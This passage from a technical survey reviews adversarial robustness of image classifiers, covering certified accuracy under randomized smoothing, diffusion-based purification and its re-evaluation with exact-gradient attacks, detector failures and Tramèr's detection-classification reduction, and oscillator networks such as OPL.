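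Denoised images still differ slightly from the clean ones the classifier trained on. Carlini and colleagues fine-tuned a CIFAR-10 classifier on denoised images, which raised certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 from 55.7% to 63.8%. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) also trains the classifier to cope with this difference and reports significant improvements.

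Other methods classify several denoised versions of each noisy copy and combine the predictions. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) found that using five denoised versions instead of one raised certified accuracy but lowered clean accuracy. The extra predictions make the leading class win more consistently, which enlarges the certified radius on easy images.

*Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024) uses a diffusion model as the classifier, without a separate one. The method gives the model each class label in turn, such as "cat", and measures how well the model removes noise from the image. It then predicts the class with the smallest error. The original form of this classifier handled only clean images, and its Lipschitz bound certified an average radius of just 0.156. Chen and colleagues derived a version for noisy images and smoothed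 it, which gave much larger radii but required up to a billion network evaluations per image.

Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, instead build denoising into the classifier. They first train a network to give similar internal representations to two copies of an image with slightly different amounts of noise, and different representations to different images. Then they fine-tune it on labelled noisy images. The finished network classifies each noisy copy in a single pass.

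### Certified accuracy since 2019

The first table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet at four $L_2$ radii.

| Method | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training with noise (2019) | 49% | 37% | 29% | 19% | Cohen and colleagues |
| Adversarial training of the smoothed classifier (2019) | 56% | 45% | 38% | 28% | Salman, Yang and colleagues |
| Custom denoiser (2020) | 33% | 14% | 6% | – | Salman, Sun and colleagues |
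| Diffusion denoiser (2022) | 71.1% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 29.5% | Carlini and colleagues |
| Single denoising classifier (2025) | 64.0% | 51.2% | 40.0% | 32.6% | Lei and colleagues |

Lei and colleagues say that their 2025 method beats diffusion denoising at every radius. They compared it with their own rerun of the 2022 method, which used a smaller and less accurate classifier and certified only 61.0% of images at a radius of 0.5. That comparison is fairer on model size, but the original 2022 results are still higher than the 2025 method's at 0.5 and 1.0. The 2025 method leads by only two or three points at 1.5 and 2.0, and with 500 test images a gap that small could be chance. Its clearer advantage is that it needs far less computation per image.

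Both diffusion-era methods certify far more images than the deterministic methods. At a radius of 1, the diffusion denoiser certified 54.3% of ImageNet images, compared with 22.4% for LipNeXt, though LipNeXt needs no sampling.

On CIFAR-10, the radii are smaller.

| Method | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training with noise (2019) | 61% | 43% | 32% | 22% | Cohen and colleagues |
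| Adversarial training of the smoothed classifier (2019) | 73% | 58% | 48% | 38% | Salman, Yang and colleagues |
| Diffusion denoiser, fine-tuned classifier (2022) | 79.3% | 65.5% | 48.7% | 35.5% | Carlini and colleagues |
| Diffusion classifier (2024) | 82.2% | 70.7% | 54.5% | 38.2% | Chen and colleagues |
| Single denoising classifier (2025) | 73.4% | 61.4% | 48.0% | 39.2% | Lei and colleagues |

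The diffusion classifier is the best of these methods up to a radius of 0.75, even though it used no extra training data and only a tenth of the usual number of votes, whereas the 2022 result relied on a classifier pretrained on a much larger dataset. At a radius of 1, the last four methods are within four points of one another, so six years of work have added very little to what adversarial training of the smoothed classifier achieved in 2019.

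*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports much higher figures for $L_1$ radii. On CIFAR-10, its certified accuracy falls only from 86.1% at a radius of 0.5 to 81.0% at 3.0, while that of an earlier vote-counting method falls from 69.8% to 29.2%. The 2026 method replaces most of the counting with a calculation on a linear approximation of the network. A certificate for the approximation holds for the network only if the approximation error is bounded, so these figures are not directly comparable with the others. An $L_1$ certificate also covers fewer images than an $L_2$ certificate of the same radius.

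### More noise, less accuracy

The radius grows in proportion to $\sigma$, but noise also hides the object the network has to recognise. Carlini and colleagues measured both effects on ImageNet.

| $L_2$ radius | $\sigma = 0.25$ | $\sigma = 0.5$ | $\sigma = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean accuracy) | 82.8% | 77.1% | 60.0% |
| 0.5 | 71.1% | 67.8% | 50.0% |
| 1.0 | 0% | 54.3% | 42.0% |
| 1.5 | 0% | 38.1% | 35.5% |
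| 2.0 | 0% | 0% | 29.5% |
| 3.0 | 0% | 0% | 13.1% |

Papers usually report the best result at each radius, so one row of a results table can describe several different classifiers. No single classifier here achieves certified accuracy of both 71.1% at radius 0.5 and 29.5% at radius 2.0. A defender has to choose one noise level in advance and accept lower certified accuracy at other radii.

Better models have raised clean accuracy at the same noise level. At $\sigma = 0.5$, Cohen and colleagues reported 57% clean accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 77.1% for the diffusion denoiser. Some of that gain comes from a stronger classifier, which reached 88.6% on images without added noise.

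*Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025) cites an earlier finding that smoothing shrinks decision regions and makes accuracy differ between classes. To see why, suppose a class occupies an interval of width 1 on a line, with another class on both sides. Its share of the votes is highest at the centre of the interval, where it gets 68% with $\sigma = 0.5$ but only 38% with $\sigma = 1$. The smoothed classifier therefore never predicts that class when $\sigma = 1$.

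### A certificate that can be wrong

Each certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong because of an unlucky sample. Over 10,000 images, that allows about ten false certificates on average. Certificates based on interval bounds or Lipschitz constants have no sampling error, though rounding and programming errors can still make them wrong.

Reducing the risk of error shrinks the largest certifiable radius only slightly. If the defender lowers the permitted chance of error from one in a thousand to one in a million, the largest radius that 100,000 votes can certify at $\sigma = 0.5$ falls from 1.91 to 1.82. Cohen and colleagues likewise found that certified accuracy was not very sensitive to this setting.

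The calculation assumes that the noise is independent of the image. If a system reuses its random numbers and an attacker can predict them, the attacker can search for an image on which the resulting noise gives a misleading result.

### Images with many pixels

Gaussian smoothing suits $L_2$ budgets, but most attacks on images use $L_\infty$ budgets. Changing each of an image's $d$ pixel values by $\varepsilon$ moves the image a Euclidean distance of $\varepsilon\sqrt{d}$. The certified change per pixel value is therefore the $L_2$ radius divided by $\sqrt{d}$, as *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) notes. The divisor is about 55 on CIFAR-10 and 388 on ImageNet.

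Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) proved in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* that for a broad class of noise distributions, independent for each pixel, the largest certifiable $L_\infty$ radius shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{d}$. Gaussian noise already achieves that rate, so no other distribution in this class can improve on it. Uniform noise within a cube or an $L_1$ ball does worse.

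Cohen and colleagues reply that larger images tolerate more noise. Averaging each 4×4 block of a 224×224 image gives a 56×56 image and cuts the noise to a quarter, so the larger image can take four times the $\sigma$ and get four times the radius. Since $\sqrt{d}$ is also four times larger, the guarantee per pixel neither shrinks nor grows with resolution, as long as the class is still recognisable in the smaller image.

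*Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) discusses a bound in which even the $L_2$ radius has a factor of $1/\sqrt{d}$. The bound also contains the typical length of the noise, which is about $\sigma\sqrt{d}$ for Gaussian noise, so the two factors cancel and leave a limit of about $5\sigma$. The radius doesn't shrink with dimension if $\sigma$ is fixed, but exceeding that limit requires more noise. At $\sigma = 1$, which already reduced clean accuracy on ImageNet to 60%, even a unanimous vote of 100,000 copies would certify only about 2.5/255 per pixel, below the standard 4/255.

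## Cleaning or rejecting suspicious inputs

Some smoothing systems use a diffusion model to clean each noisy copy of an image before the vote. Purification usually cleans the image once, without a vote, and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. A detector leaves the image unchanged but returns no label if the image looks suspicious. Neither defence requires retraining the classifier, so a defender can add either one to an existing system.

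An attacker facing a purifier needs a change that still produces a wrong label after cleaning, while one facing a detector needs the changed image to get a wrong label and also pass as normal. Detectors sometimes reject unaltered images, and an attacker who only wants to disrupt the system can cause rejections on purpose.

### How diffusion purification works

Early purifiers used generative models other than diffusion models. *DiffAttack* (2023) lists several, including Defense-GAN and the PixelDefend system described earlier. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) introduced DiffPure, which uses a diffusion model trained without adversarial examples. DiffPure processes every image, attacked or not, in three steps.

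1. Add Gaussian noise up to a chosen time $t^*$, with the same formula that produces the diffusion model's noisy training images.
2. Run the diffusion model back from $t^*$ to 0 in many small steps. Each step removes some of the noise that the model predicts and adds a smaller amount of fresh noise.
3. Give the resulting image to the classifier.

For $L_\infty$ attacks on CIFAR-10, Nie and colleagues set $t^*$ to 0.1, or 100 of the 1,000 steps that would turn an image into pure noise. With the usual noise schedule, this is equivalent to adding noise with a standard deviation of about 0.17 to pixel values between 0 and 1. An attacker with a budget of 8/255 can change each value by at most about 0.031, so the noise looks more than large enough to hide the attack.

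But the attacker chooses all 3,072 changes together, while the noise is independent for each value. A full-budget perturbation has a Euclidean length of 1.74, and the noise has a standard deviation of only 0.17 along that direction. The noisy copies of the clean and attacked images therefore lie about ten standard deviations apart. Because the noise does not hide the perturbation, the diffusion model has to remove it. With less noise, the model makes only small changes to the image, and more of the perturbation survives.

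With 300 steps, the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.62 and the separation falls to 2.8 standard deviations. The noise has also destroyed much of the picture, so the diffusion model may fill the gaps with details of another class. Even a realistic result may not suit the classifier. *Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses* (2025) points out that diffusion models push unfamiliar images towards the nearest ones in their training distribution, whereas classifiers learn to tolerate variation.

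Nie and colleagues prove that adding noise brings the distributions of clean and attacked images closer together, but this doesn't say how close they are at $t^*$. They also bound the distance between the purified image $\hat{x}$ and the clean image $x$. If $\delta$ is the perturbation, then with high probability

$$\|\hat{x}-x\| \le \|\delta\| + C_1\sqrt{e^{2\gamma(t^*)}-1} + C_2\,\gamma(t^*).$$

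Here $C_1$ and $C_2$ are constants and $\gamma$ increases with $t^*$. The last two terms represent the damage from too much noise. However, the bound is smallest at $t^*=0$, where the system does no purification, so the bound cannot show that purification removes any of the perturbation.

As Nie and colleagues increased $t^*$, clean accuracy fell steadily, while robust accuracy rose and then fell. In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) found the same pattern with a stronger attack, and robust accuracy declined after 200 steps.

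### DiffPure under better gradients

In its original evaluation, DiffPure outperformed adversarial training. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, its clean accuracy was 89.02% and its robust accuracy was 70.64%. The robust accuracy was 5.4 points higher than that of the best adversarially trained network of the same architecture without extra data. A larger classifier raised robust accuracy to 71.29%. On ImageNet at 4/255, robust accuracy was 40.93% with a 50-layer network. Nie and colleagues used AutoAttack, averaged the gradient over 20 random draws and tested 512 images.

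The weak point was the gradient used in the attack. An attack on the whole system has to backpropagate from the classifier's loss through every denoising step to the original pixels, and storing all the steps takes too much memory. Nie and colleagues instead used the adjoint method, which finds the gradient by solving a second equation that traces the purification in reverse. This gradient would be exact if the steps were infinitely small, but a computer takes larger steps, and the resulting errors can mislead the attack.

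Lee and Kim found a better approximation. A diffusion model can remove the same total amount of noise in fewer, larger steps, so they backpropagated through a shortened purification that fitted in memory. They then tested the resulting images on the real defence. They also replaced AutoAttack with 200-step PGD but kept the 20 draws. Robust accuracy fell to 46.84%, or 51.13% with the larger classifier.

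Both changes made the attack stronger. PGD with adjoint gradients left 74.38% accuracy, and the better gradient lowered this by more than 27 points. AutoAttack with the better gradient left 63.60%. AutoAttack is usually the stronger test for deterministic networks, but here it made a random defence look much more robust than it was.

The same attack was even more effective against GDMP, a purifier that steers its output to stay close to the input. GDMP's original evaluation used the stand-in gradients of Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), which left about 75% accuracy. Lee and Kim reduced that to 24.06%. Removing the steering raised accuracy to 38.44%, probably because staying close to an attacked image preserves more of the perturbation.

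Later evaluations computed the exact gradient with a technique called checkpointing. The program saves the image after each denoising step, but not the calculations that produced it. On the way back, it repeats one step at a time, differentiates it, and applies the chain rule:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial x_t} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial x_{t-1}}\,\frac{\partial x_{t-1}}{\partial x_t}.$$

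This roughly doubles the attack's running time but avoids storing the whole calculation at once. *ADBM* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2024) used exact gradients to reduce DiffPure's robust accuracy to 45.83%. Doubling either the number of draws or PGD steps did not reduce it significantly further, which suggests this kind of attack was near its limit.

Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, also used exact gradients, and purified each finished adversarial example 50 times to average out the randomness. On 510 images, they measured an accuracy of 42.75% under APGD and 41.76% under PGD. On 100 ImageNet images at 4/255, accuracy was 22% for the 50-layer network and 34% for a wider one, compared with 40.93% and 44.39% in the original tests.

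The table summarises the CIFAR-10 results at 8/255. The classifiers and test images differ slightly between rows, so gaps of two or three points mean little.

| Evaluation | Gradient | Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | Stand-in for the purifier (BPDA) | BPDA with averaging | 81.40% |
| Nie and colleagues | Adjoint method | AutoAttack, 20 draws | 70.64% |
| Lee and Kim | Shortened purification | PGD, 200 steps, 20 draws | 46.84% |
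| Li and colleagues | Exact | PGD, 200 steps, 20 draws | 45.83% |
| Du and colleagues | Exact | PGD, 100 steps, 20 draws | 41.76% |

One result in the original paper hinted that the attack was failing. When Nie and colleagues removed the fresh noise from the denoising steps, robust accuracy dropped from 70.64% to 39.86%, which they took to mean that the randomness protected the classifier. Using exact gradients, Li and colleagues measured 45.83% with the fresh noise and 41.21% without it, so most of the noise's apparent benefit had come from disrupting the original attack.

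Purification still provides some robustness. An ordinary classifier has essentially no robust accuracy at 8/255, while one behind DiffPure keeps more than 40%, and its clean accuracy was 93.33% when Du and colleagues averaged 50 purifications. The robust accuracy is close to that of Madry's 2018 model but more than 30 points below that of the best adversarially trained network.

Under Lee and Kim's attack, adding DiffPure to one adversarially trained network lowered its robust accuracy from 69.03% to 58.24%, and to 52.97% with twice as many noising steps. Nie and colleagues had reported that the combination helped.

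Papers still cite DiffPure's old figure of 71.29%. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* compares its own 76.63% with that figure, despite four years of re-evaluation between the two results. Both figures come from AutoAttack rather than the PGD attack that proved stronger against DiffPure.

### Counting success when the defence is random

With DiffPure, a classifier can label the same adversarial example correctly on one run and wrongly on the next, so robust accuracy depends on how an evaluator counts the results of repeated runs. Suppose three attacked images have a 10%, 40% and 60% chance of being mislabelled on each run.

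- If the system purifies each image once, its expected accuracy is 63%.
- If it purifies each image many times and takes a majority vote, it gets the first two right and the third wrong, so its accuracy is 67%.
- If the attacker can submit each image ten times and needs only one wrong label, the chances that the defence survives are 35%, 0.6% and 0.01%, and its accuracy is about 12%.

Which count is right depends on the application. A login system might block a user after ten failed attempts, but a spammer can send the same picture indefinitely. Wang, Fu and colleagues (*DiffHammer*, 2024) argue that evaluations based on one purification understate the risk of resubmission. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (*DiffBreak*, 2024) combine the stricter count with corrected gradients and report that robust accuracy drops below 17.19%. Unmodified images can also get a wrong label on some runs, so a fair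 comparison would apply the same count to them.

Kassis and colleagues also found faults in the earlier attacks that used checkpointing. A widely used program rounded the time steps, so the denoiser could run at slightly different times in the forward and backward passes. For purifiers that steer towards the input, the code ignored the gradient through the steering. Some recent purifiers start from pure noise and use the input only for steering, so an attack with this fault misses the only path by which the input affects the output.

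One argument against purifying inputs with a diffusion model is that a gradient-based attack makes the denoiser itself produce images that the classifier gets wrong. Those who defend purification usually assume that the diffusion model returns natural images whatever its input. But the denoiser is a neural network with errors of its own, and an attacker who can differentiate through it can exploit them by changing only its input, not its weights.

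A majority vote over many purified copies of an input recovered some of the lost robustness against attacks with a norm budget. Even with the vote, another attack from the same paper, which spreads smooth changes across neighbouring pixels, brought accuracy close to 0%. Kassis and colleagues distinguish this attack from the norm-bounded ones, so the result doesn't show that accuracy is zero under a norm budget of 8/255.

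The way successes are counted can also overstate an attack's strength. Purification is random, so an attack that stops at the first wrong label may have found only an unlucky draw. *DiffAttack*, which adds a loss at the intermediate purification steps, reported that DiffPure kept only 46.88% accuracy. When Du and colleagues ran that attack and purified each finished example 50 times, accuracy was 61.57%. In three trials on the same 60 images, they measured accuracy between 48.33% and 58.33% with one purification per image, and between 55.00% and 58.33% with 50.

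### Newer purifiers and energy-based models

An energy-based model assigns low values, called energies, to likely images and high values to unlikely ones. One purifier uses such a model to change the image in 1,500 small, noisy steps towards lower energy before a classifier labels it. In the original tests, this defence had 54.9% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 against BPDA. Du and colleagues trained a version with smooth activation functions, which made exact gradients easier to use. Its robust accuracy was 49.8% against BPDA but only 6.08% against an attack using exact gradients.

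A long, random purification can change the image in ways that BPDA's stand-in doesn't capture. In tests by Du and colleagues, DiffPure kept 86.08% accuracy under BPDA, more than twice its accuracy under exact gradients. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) also reports concerns that a purifier's randomness masks gradients.

This casts doubt on *PurSAMERE* (2026), which claims 69.08% robust accuracy for a purifier that uses no randomness at test time. The attacker in its tests rightly knows the purifier and its random seed, but uses approximate BPDA gradients. Running up to 200 attack steps doesn't help if those gradients point in the wrong direction. *NADD* (2026) has a better test procedure, because its purifier takes 38 steps, few enough to compute full gradients, and the tests use PGD with 20 draws.

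Li and colleagues designed ADBM to improve on DiffPure by fine-tuning the diffusion model to turn noisy attacked images back into clean ones. Under their own exact-gradient attack, ADBM had 47.7% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 42.2% for DiffPure. But the fine-tuning uses PGD to find perturbations that fool the classifier after purification. ADBM is therefore not an alternative to adversarial training, because its diffusion model is trained on adversarial examples even though the classifier is not.

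Purifiers can also be made much faster while keeping some of their protection. *Instant Adversarial Purification with Adversarial Consistency Distillation* (2024) describes a purifier that cleans an image in one step with no randomness. Under Diff-PGD, an attack aimed at diffusion purifiers, a vision transformer classifying the cleaned images kept 34.1% accuracy, compared with 16.6% for the earlier method.

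Short purifications make exact gradients easier for both attackers and evaluators to compute. *Keep It Real* (2025) describes a failed attack that used a second network to approximate a diffusion purifier's gradient. PGD with gradients computed through all nine steps of a weaker purifier left an average accuracy of 28.1%, or 19.9% after allowing for the system's errors on clean images.

Purification does better when the attacker cannot use the defence's gradients. On SVHN at 8/255, Li and colleagues tried three attacks that only query the model and one that transfers examples from an undefended network. DiffPure averaged 92.20% accuracy, compared with 81.38% for the best adversarially trained network. However, an attacker who transferred examples from a substitute network with its own purifier might succeed more often.

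*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested simple transformations on 60 web-shop pages that an AI agent reads as images, and they worked much less well against an attacker who knew about them. JPEG compression gave 40.0% robust accuracy against an attacker who did not know about it and 8.3% against one who did. Adding noise gave 39.6% and 12.1% respectively.

How well a purifier works also depends on its training data. When Du and colleagues used a diffusion model trained on pictures of food to purify inputs to a CIFAR-10 classifier, clean accuracy was 82.75%, but robust accuracy was 7.65%. A model trained on a mixture of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet pictures gave a robust accuracy of 37.89%, about the same as one trained on CIFAR-10 alone. Purification is "plug and play" in that the classifier needs no retraining, but it still requires a generative model suited to the classifier's images.

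### Ten detectors

A detector checks for a property that separates adversarial examples from normal images. For example, the two culled networks described earlier tended to disagree on attacked digits. This defence works only if an attacker cannot produce an adversarial example without that property.

Suppose $D(x)$ is a detector's score and the system rejects any image with a positive score. An attacker who knows this can look for a change that fools both parts at once:

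$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\; \mathcal{L}(F_\theta(x+\delta),y) - \lambda\max\big(0,\,D(x+\delta)\big).$$

The first term pushes the image towards a wrong label. The second applies only while the detector would reject the image, and pushes the detector's score back towards the accepted range. The weight $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. If the detector is a neural network, the attacker can differentiate both terms and use PGD.

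Carlini and Wagner examined ten detectors in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) and bypassed all of them. Many failed even when the attacker did not know a detector was present. The designers had tested these detectors on weaker attacks, and the detectors relied on properties of those attacks that adversarial examples do not generally share.

Ten failures do not prove that the eleventh detector will fail. A general argument has to show what a successful detector would imply.

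### Turning a detector into a classifier

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) argues that a system with a detector that is robust on an image $x$ at distance $\varepsilon$ can be turned into a classifier that never rejects and is robust on $x$ at distance $\varepsilon/2$. The system with a detector counts as robust if it labels $x$ correctly and, for every other image within $\varepsilon$ of $x$, either gives the same label or rejects.

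Given an input $x'$, the new classifier searches the images within $\varepsilon/2$ of $x'$ until it finds one that the detector accepts, and returns that image's label.

To see why this works, suppose an attacker has moved $x$ by at most $\varepsilon/2$ to reach $x'$. The original $x$ lies within the search area and the detector accepts it, so the search always finds something. If it finds another image $z$ first, $z$ is within $\varepsilon/2$ of $x'$ and so, by the triangle inequality, within $\varepsilon$ of $x$. The system must therefore either reject $z$ or label it correctly, and since it accepted $z$, the label is correct.

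The search is too slow to run in practice. With a search distance of 4/255, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to nine levels, which allows about $10^{2931}$ images. But building the classifier needs no training data beyond what the detector used, so data that is enough for a robust detector is also enough, in principle, for a robust classifier.

This gives a way to check claims of robustness. Suppose a paper reports that its classifier mislabels 5% of clean CIFAR-10 images, its detector rejects another 5%, and the best attack at 16/255 gets a wrong label past the detector on 10% of images. If no attack could do better, the system would be robust on at least 80% of images at 16/255. That would imply that a classifier exists with at least 80% robust accuracy at 8/255, well above the 73.71% of the leading model on RobustBench.

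Tramèr applied this test to 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the claimed results implied a classifier far more robust than any known at the time. Either the designers had unknowingly solved a much harder problem, or they had tested their detectors with attacks that were too weak. The long record of broken defences makes the second explanation much more likely, although the argument doesn't provide an attack that breaks any particular detector.

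The reduction does not rule out less ambitious detectors, because it turns a detector into a classifier that is robust only at half the distance, and classifiers are often much more robust to smaller changes. For example, the Swin-B network with a gradient penalty had 51.58% robust accuracy on ImageNet at 4/255 and 66.20% at 2/255. A detector that reached 66% at 4/255 would improve on the network's accuracy at that distance, but would only imply a classifier with about the accuracy the network already has at 2/255.

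A certified classifier can be turned into a useful detector that answers only when it can certify its label at radius $r$, and rejects the input otherwise. Suppose the detector certifies the correct label for an image $x$, and also certifies a label for an altered version at most $2r$ away. The point halfway between the two images lies within $r$ of both, so both must have the same label. The Lipschitz network LipNeXt certifies 81.7% of CIFAR-10 images at an $L_2$ radius of 36/255. Used as a detector, it would protect the same 81.7% at 72/255, but it would reject or mislabel the rest even without an attack.

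Because the search is slow, the reduction doesn't show that an efficient detector gives an efficient classifier. A fast, robust detector might therefore exist even if every equally robust classifier is too slow to run. The reduction also doesn't apply to a detector that works only because attackers don't know about it, or to one that judges a series of queries instead of a single image. Such detectors may stop some real attackers, but tests that use a white-box attacker and a single image show little about how well they work.

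## Robustness from architecture and pretraining

A network might resist attacks because of its architecture or because of what it learned in pretraining without labels. It would then not need adversarial examples, a proof or input cleaning. This is plausible because many different functions fit the same training images, and the architecture and starting weights influence which one training finds. Lipschitz layers are an architectural defence with a bound on how far the output can move when the input changes, and without such a bound the only evidence of robustness is that attacks have failed.

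### Earlier designs

The k-winners-take-all network, described earlier, keeps only the largest values in each layer, which hides its gradient without making it robust.

In 2020, Dapello, Marques and colleagues put a fixed model of the primary visual cortex in front of a trainable network. The model's filters respond to edges of particular sizes and orientations, and it adds random noise to their outputs. They reported better resistance to white-box attacks on ImageNet, but at perturbation budgets well below the usual 4/255.

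A neural differential equation replaces a stack of layers with an equation that describes how the network's internal state changes over time. In 2021, Kang, Song and colleagues trained one to have stable resting points, so that a slightly perturbed input would settle at the same point as the original.

Stable resting points don't keep the boundary between classes away from the inputs. Suppose the state is a single number that follows $dz/dt = z - z^3$, which takes any positive start to 1 ("cat") and any negative start to −1 ("dog"). A state that starts at 0.1 is almost exactly 1 after ten units of time. A tiny change to the start then changes the end by only about 0.000002 times as much, so the gradient has nearly vanished. Yet moving the start from 0.1 to −0.01 changes the class from cat to dog.

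The RobustBench entry whose differential-equation block apparently added no robustness was a network of this kind.

Pruning removes weights from a network, which leaves it less capacity to fit fragile details. Some pruned networks remain very accurate on images with blur, fog and other natural corruptions. *Artificial Kuramoto Oscillatory Neurons* (Miyato, Löwe et al., 2024) lists one with 96.56% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images and about 90% on corrupted ones. Its accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 is 0.00%, so robustness to natural corruptions does not imply robustness to attacks.

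Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, a more recent architecture, learn a curve for each connection instead of a single weight. *KAN-Robust-Bench* (2026) found that design choices in these networks affect robustness, but that adversarial training was still the most effective defence against gradient-based attacks.

### Networks of coupled oscillators

The most striking current claim of robustness comes from networks whose units oscillate. *Adversarial Defense via Neural Oscillation inspired Gradient Masking* (2022) describes an earlier design of this type that resisted white-box attacks better than standard spiking neurons did. The paper attributes this to a form of gradient masking, in which very steep gradients destabilise backpropagation and so weaken the attack.

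Miyato and colleagues built theirs on the Kuramoto model, which physicists use to study how oscillators synchronise. In its original form, each oscillator $i$ has an angle $\theta_i$ that changes at the rate

$$\frac{d\theta_i}{dt} = \omega_i + \sum_j J_{ij}\sin(\theta_j-\theta_i).$$

Here $\omega_i$ is the oscillator's natural frequency. A positive connection $J_{ij}$ pulls two oscillators towards the same angle, and a negative one pushes them towards opposite angles.

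In the network, each oscillator is an arrow $x_i$ of length 1 with $N$ coordinates. With $N=2$ it moves on a circle, as in the original model. At each step, the network computes

$$\Delta x_i = \Omega_i x_i + \mathrm{Proj}_{x_i}\Big(c_i + \sum_j J_{ij}x_j\Big), \qquad x_i \leftarrow \frac{x_i+\gamma\,\Delta x_i}{\|x_i+\gamma\,\Delta x_i\|}.$$

The matrix $\Omega_i$ rotates the arrow, $c_i$ carries information from the image, and $\gamma$ is the step size. The projection $\mathrm{Proj}_{x_i}$ removes the part of the pull that points along the arrow, leaving only the part that turns it. After a few steps, a readout computes the lengths of weighted sums of arrows and passes them to the next block. If an attack disturbs some of the arrows, their neighbours may pull them back into alignment.

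Miyato and colleagues trained a convolutional oscillator network with $N=2$ on CIFAR-10 without adversarial examples. It reached 88.91% clean accuracy and 58.91% robust accuracy at 8/255, under AutoAttack with the gradient averaged over random draws. A control network with the same repeated convolutions but no oscillators reached 93.46% clean accuracy and 0.00% robust accuracy. Noise tolerance alone does not explain the difference, because a standard network trained on noisy images reached only 25.5% robust accuracy.

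The robustness is also fragile. In a version that combines convolution with attention, increasing $N$ from 2 to 4 reduced robust accuracy from 51.56% to 0.00%. In another test, removing the projection reduced robust accuracy from 64.9% to 0.1% and raised clean accuracy from 84.6% to 89.9%.

A single oscillator with a fixed pull shows one way the projection could matter. Let $\theta$ be the angle between the arrow and the pull, and $s$ the strength of the pull multiplied by the step size. One step changes the angle to

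$$\theta-\arctan(s\sin\theta) \;\text{ with the projection,}\qquad \arctan\frac{\sin\theta}{s+\cos\theta} \;\text{ without it.}$$

With $s=10$ and a starting angle of 0.1 radians, the arrow without the projection moves to 0.009 and settles. With the projection, it overshoots to −0.68, then jumps to 0.73 and back to −0.69. An arrow that starts at −0.1 makes the same jumps with the signs reversed. Two arrows that start almost together therefore end up far apart and stay apart, so a gradient computed for one is a poor guide to the other. When $s$ is below 2, the arrow settles with or without the projection.

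Miyato and colleagues describe the oscillators at $N=2$ as noisy, with states that fluctuate from step to step. Measuring the step sizes in a trained network would show whether overshooting is a cause. Overshooting cannot be the whole explanation, since a single arrow with $N=4$ would overshoot in the same way.

### Oscillatory Predictive Learning

In September 2026, Habibi, Ziu and colleagues added pretraining to this architecture in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*. They call the combination Oscillatory Predictive Learning (OPL) and train it in two stages.

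The first stage uses a method called X-PhiNet, which trains the network on the images without their labels. It makes two altered versions of each image, for example by cropping it or changing its colours, and the network learns to predict its own representation of one version from the other. A second copy of the network, whose weights slowly follow those of the first, helps keep the representations stable. In the second stage, Habibi and colleagues add a classification layer to the slowly updated copy and train it on the labelled images with the ordinary loss. Each stage lasts 400 epochs, and neither uses adversarial examples.

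The network has three blocks of oscillators, and each block takes three steps from random starting angles. Because these angles are random, Habibi and colleagues tested the network with the randomised version of AutoAttack, which runs only the two APGD attacks, and they averaged each gradient over 20 draws. At 8/255, robust accuracy was 76.63% on CIFAR-10, averaged over five trained networks, and 50.44% on CIFAR-100.

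The table gives their CIFAR-10 results for different parts and settings.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-50 | 82.17% | 0.31% |
| ResNet-50 with the pretraining | 82.04% | 0.17% |
| Oscillators without the pretraining | 84.99% | 64.98% |
| OPL, $N=2$, three steps per block | 86.81% | 76.63% |
| OPL, $N=2$, five steps per block | 65.36% | 54.05% |
| OPL, $N=4$, three steps per block | 92.06% | 0.03% |

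Pretraining did not improve the standard network's result but raised the oscillators' by nearly 12 points. SimSiam, a similar pretraining method, gave 74.80%, while BYOL gave 46.15%, well below the result without pretraining.

Habibi and colleagues suggest that with $N=2$ the oscillators are so tightly coupled that individual features cannot follow the attacker's gradient, while $N=4$ leaves enough freedom for a perturbation to avoid the coupling. They present this as a conjecture and have no theory that predicts which settings will be robust. One would also expect a drop from 76.63% to 0.03% after one change if $N=2$ disrupts the gradient and $N=4$ doesn't.

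### How good is the evidence?

The attack reportedly fooled OPL on only 12% of the images OPL had classified correctly, compared with 21% for the leading adversarially trained network on RobustBench.

Some of the tests support the claim. Robust accuracy fell from 79.80% with 10 PGD steps to 76.10% with 100, so the attack was still making some progress. Robust accuracy was higher, at 81.81%, under Square Attack, which uses no gradients, as expected if the gradients are sound. A variant with fixed starting angles had 85.25% clean accuracy and 76.81% robust accuracy, so randomness at test time does not seem to be what stops the attack.

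These tests are weaker than they look. Under an $L_2$ budget of 0.5, increasing the attack from 10 to 100 steps lowered accuracy only from 82.32% to 82.11%, and such a small drop is a warning sign of gradient masking. OPL's random starts make its output vary between queries, so Square Attack may keep useless changes and discard useful ones. The variant with fixed angles avoids this problem, but its gradients could still be misleading if the oscillators overshoot.

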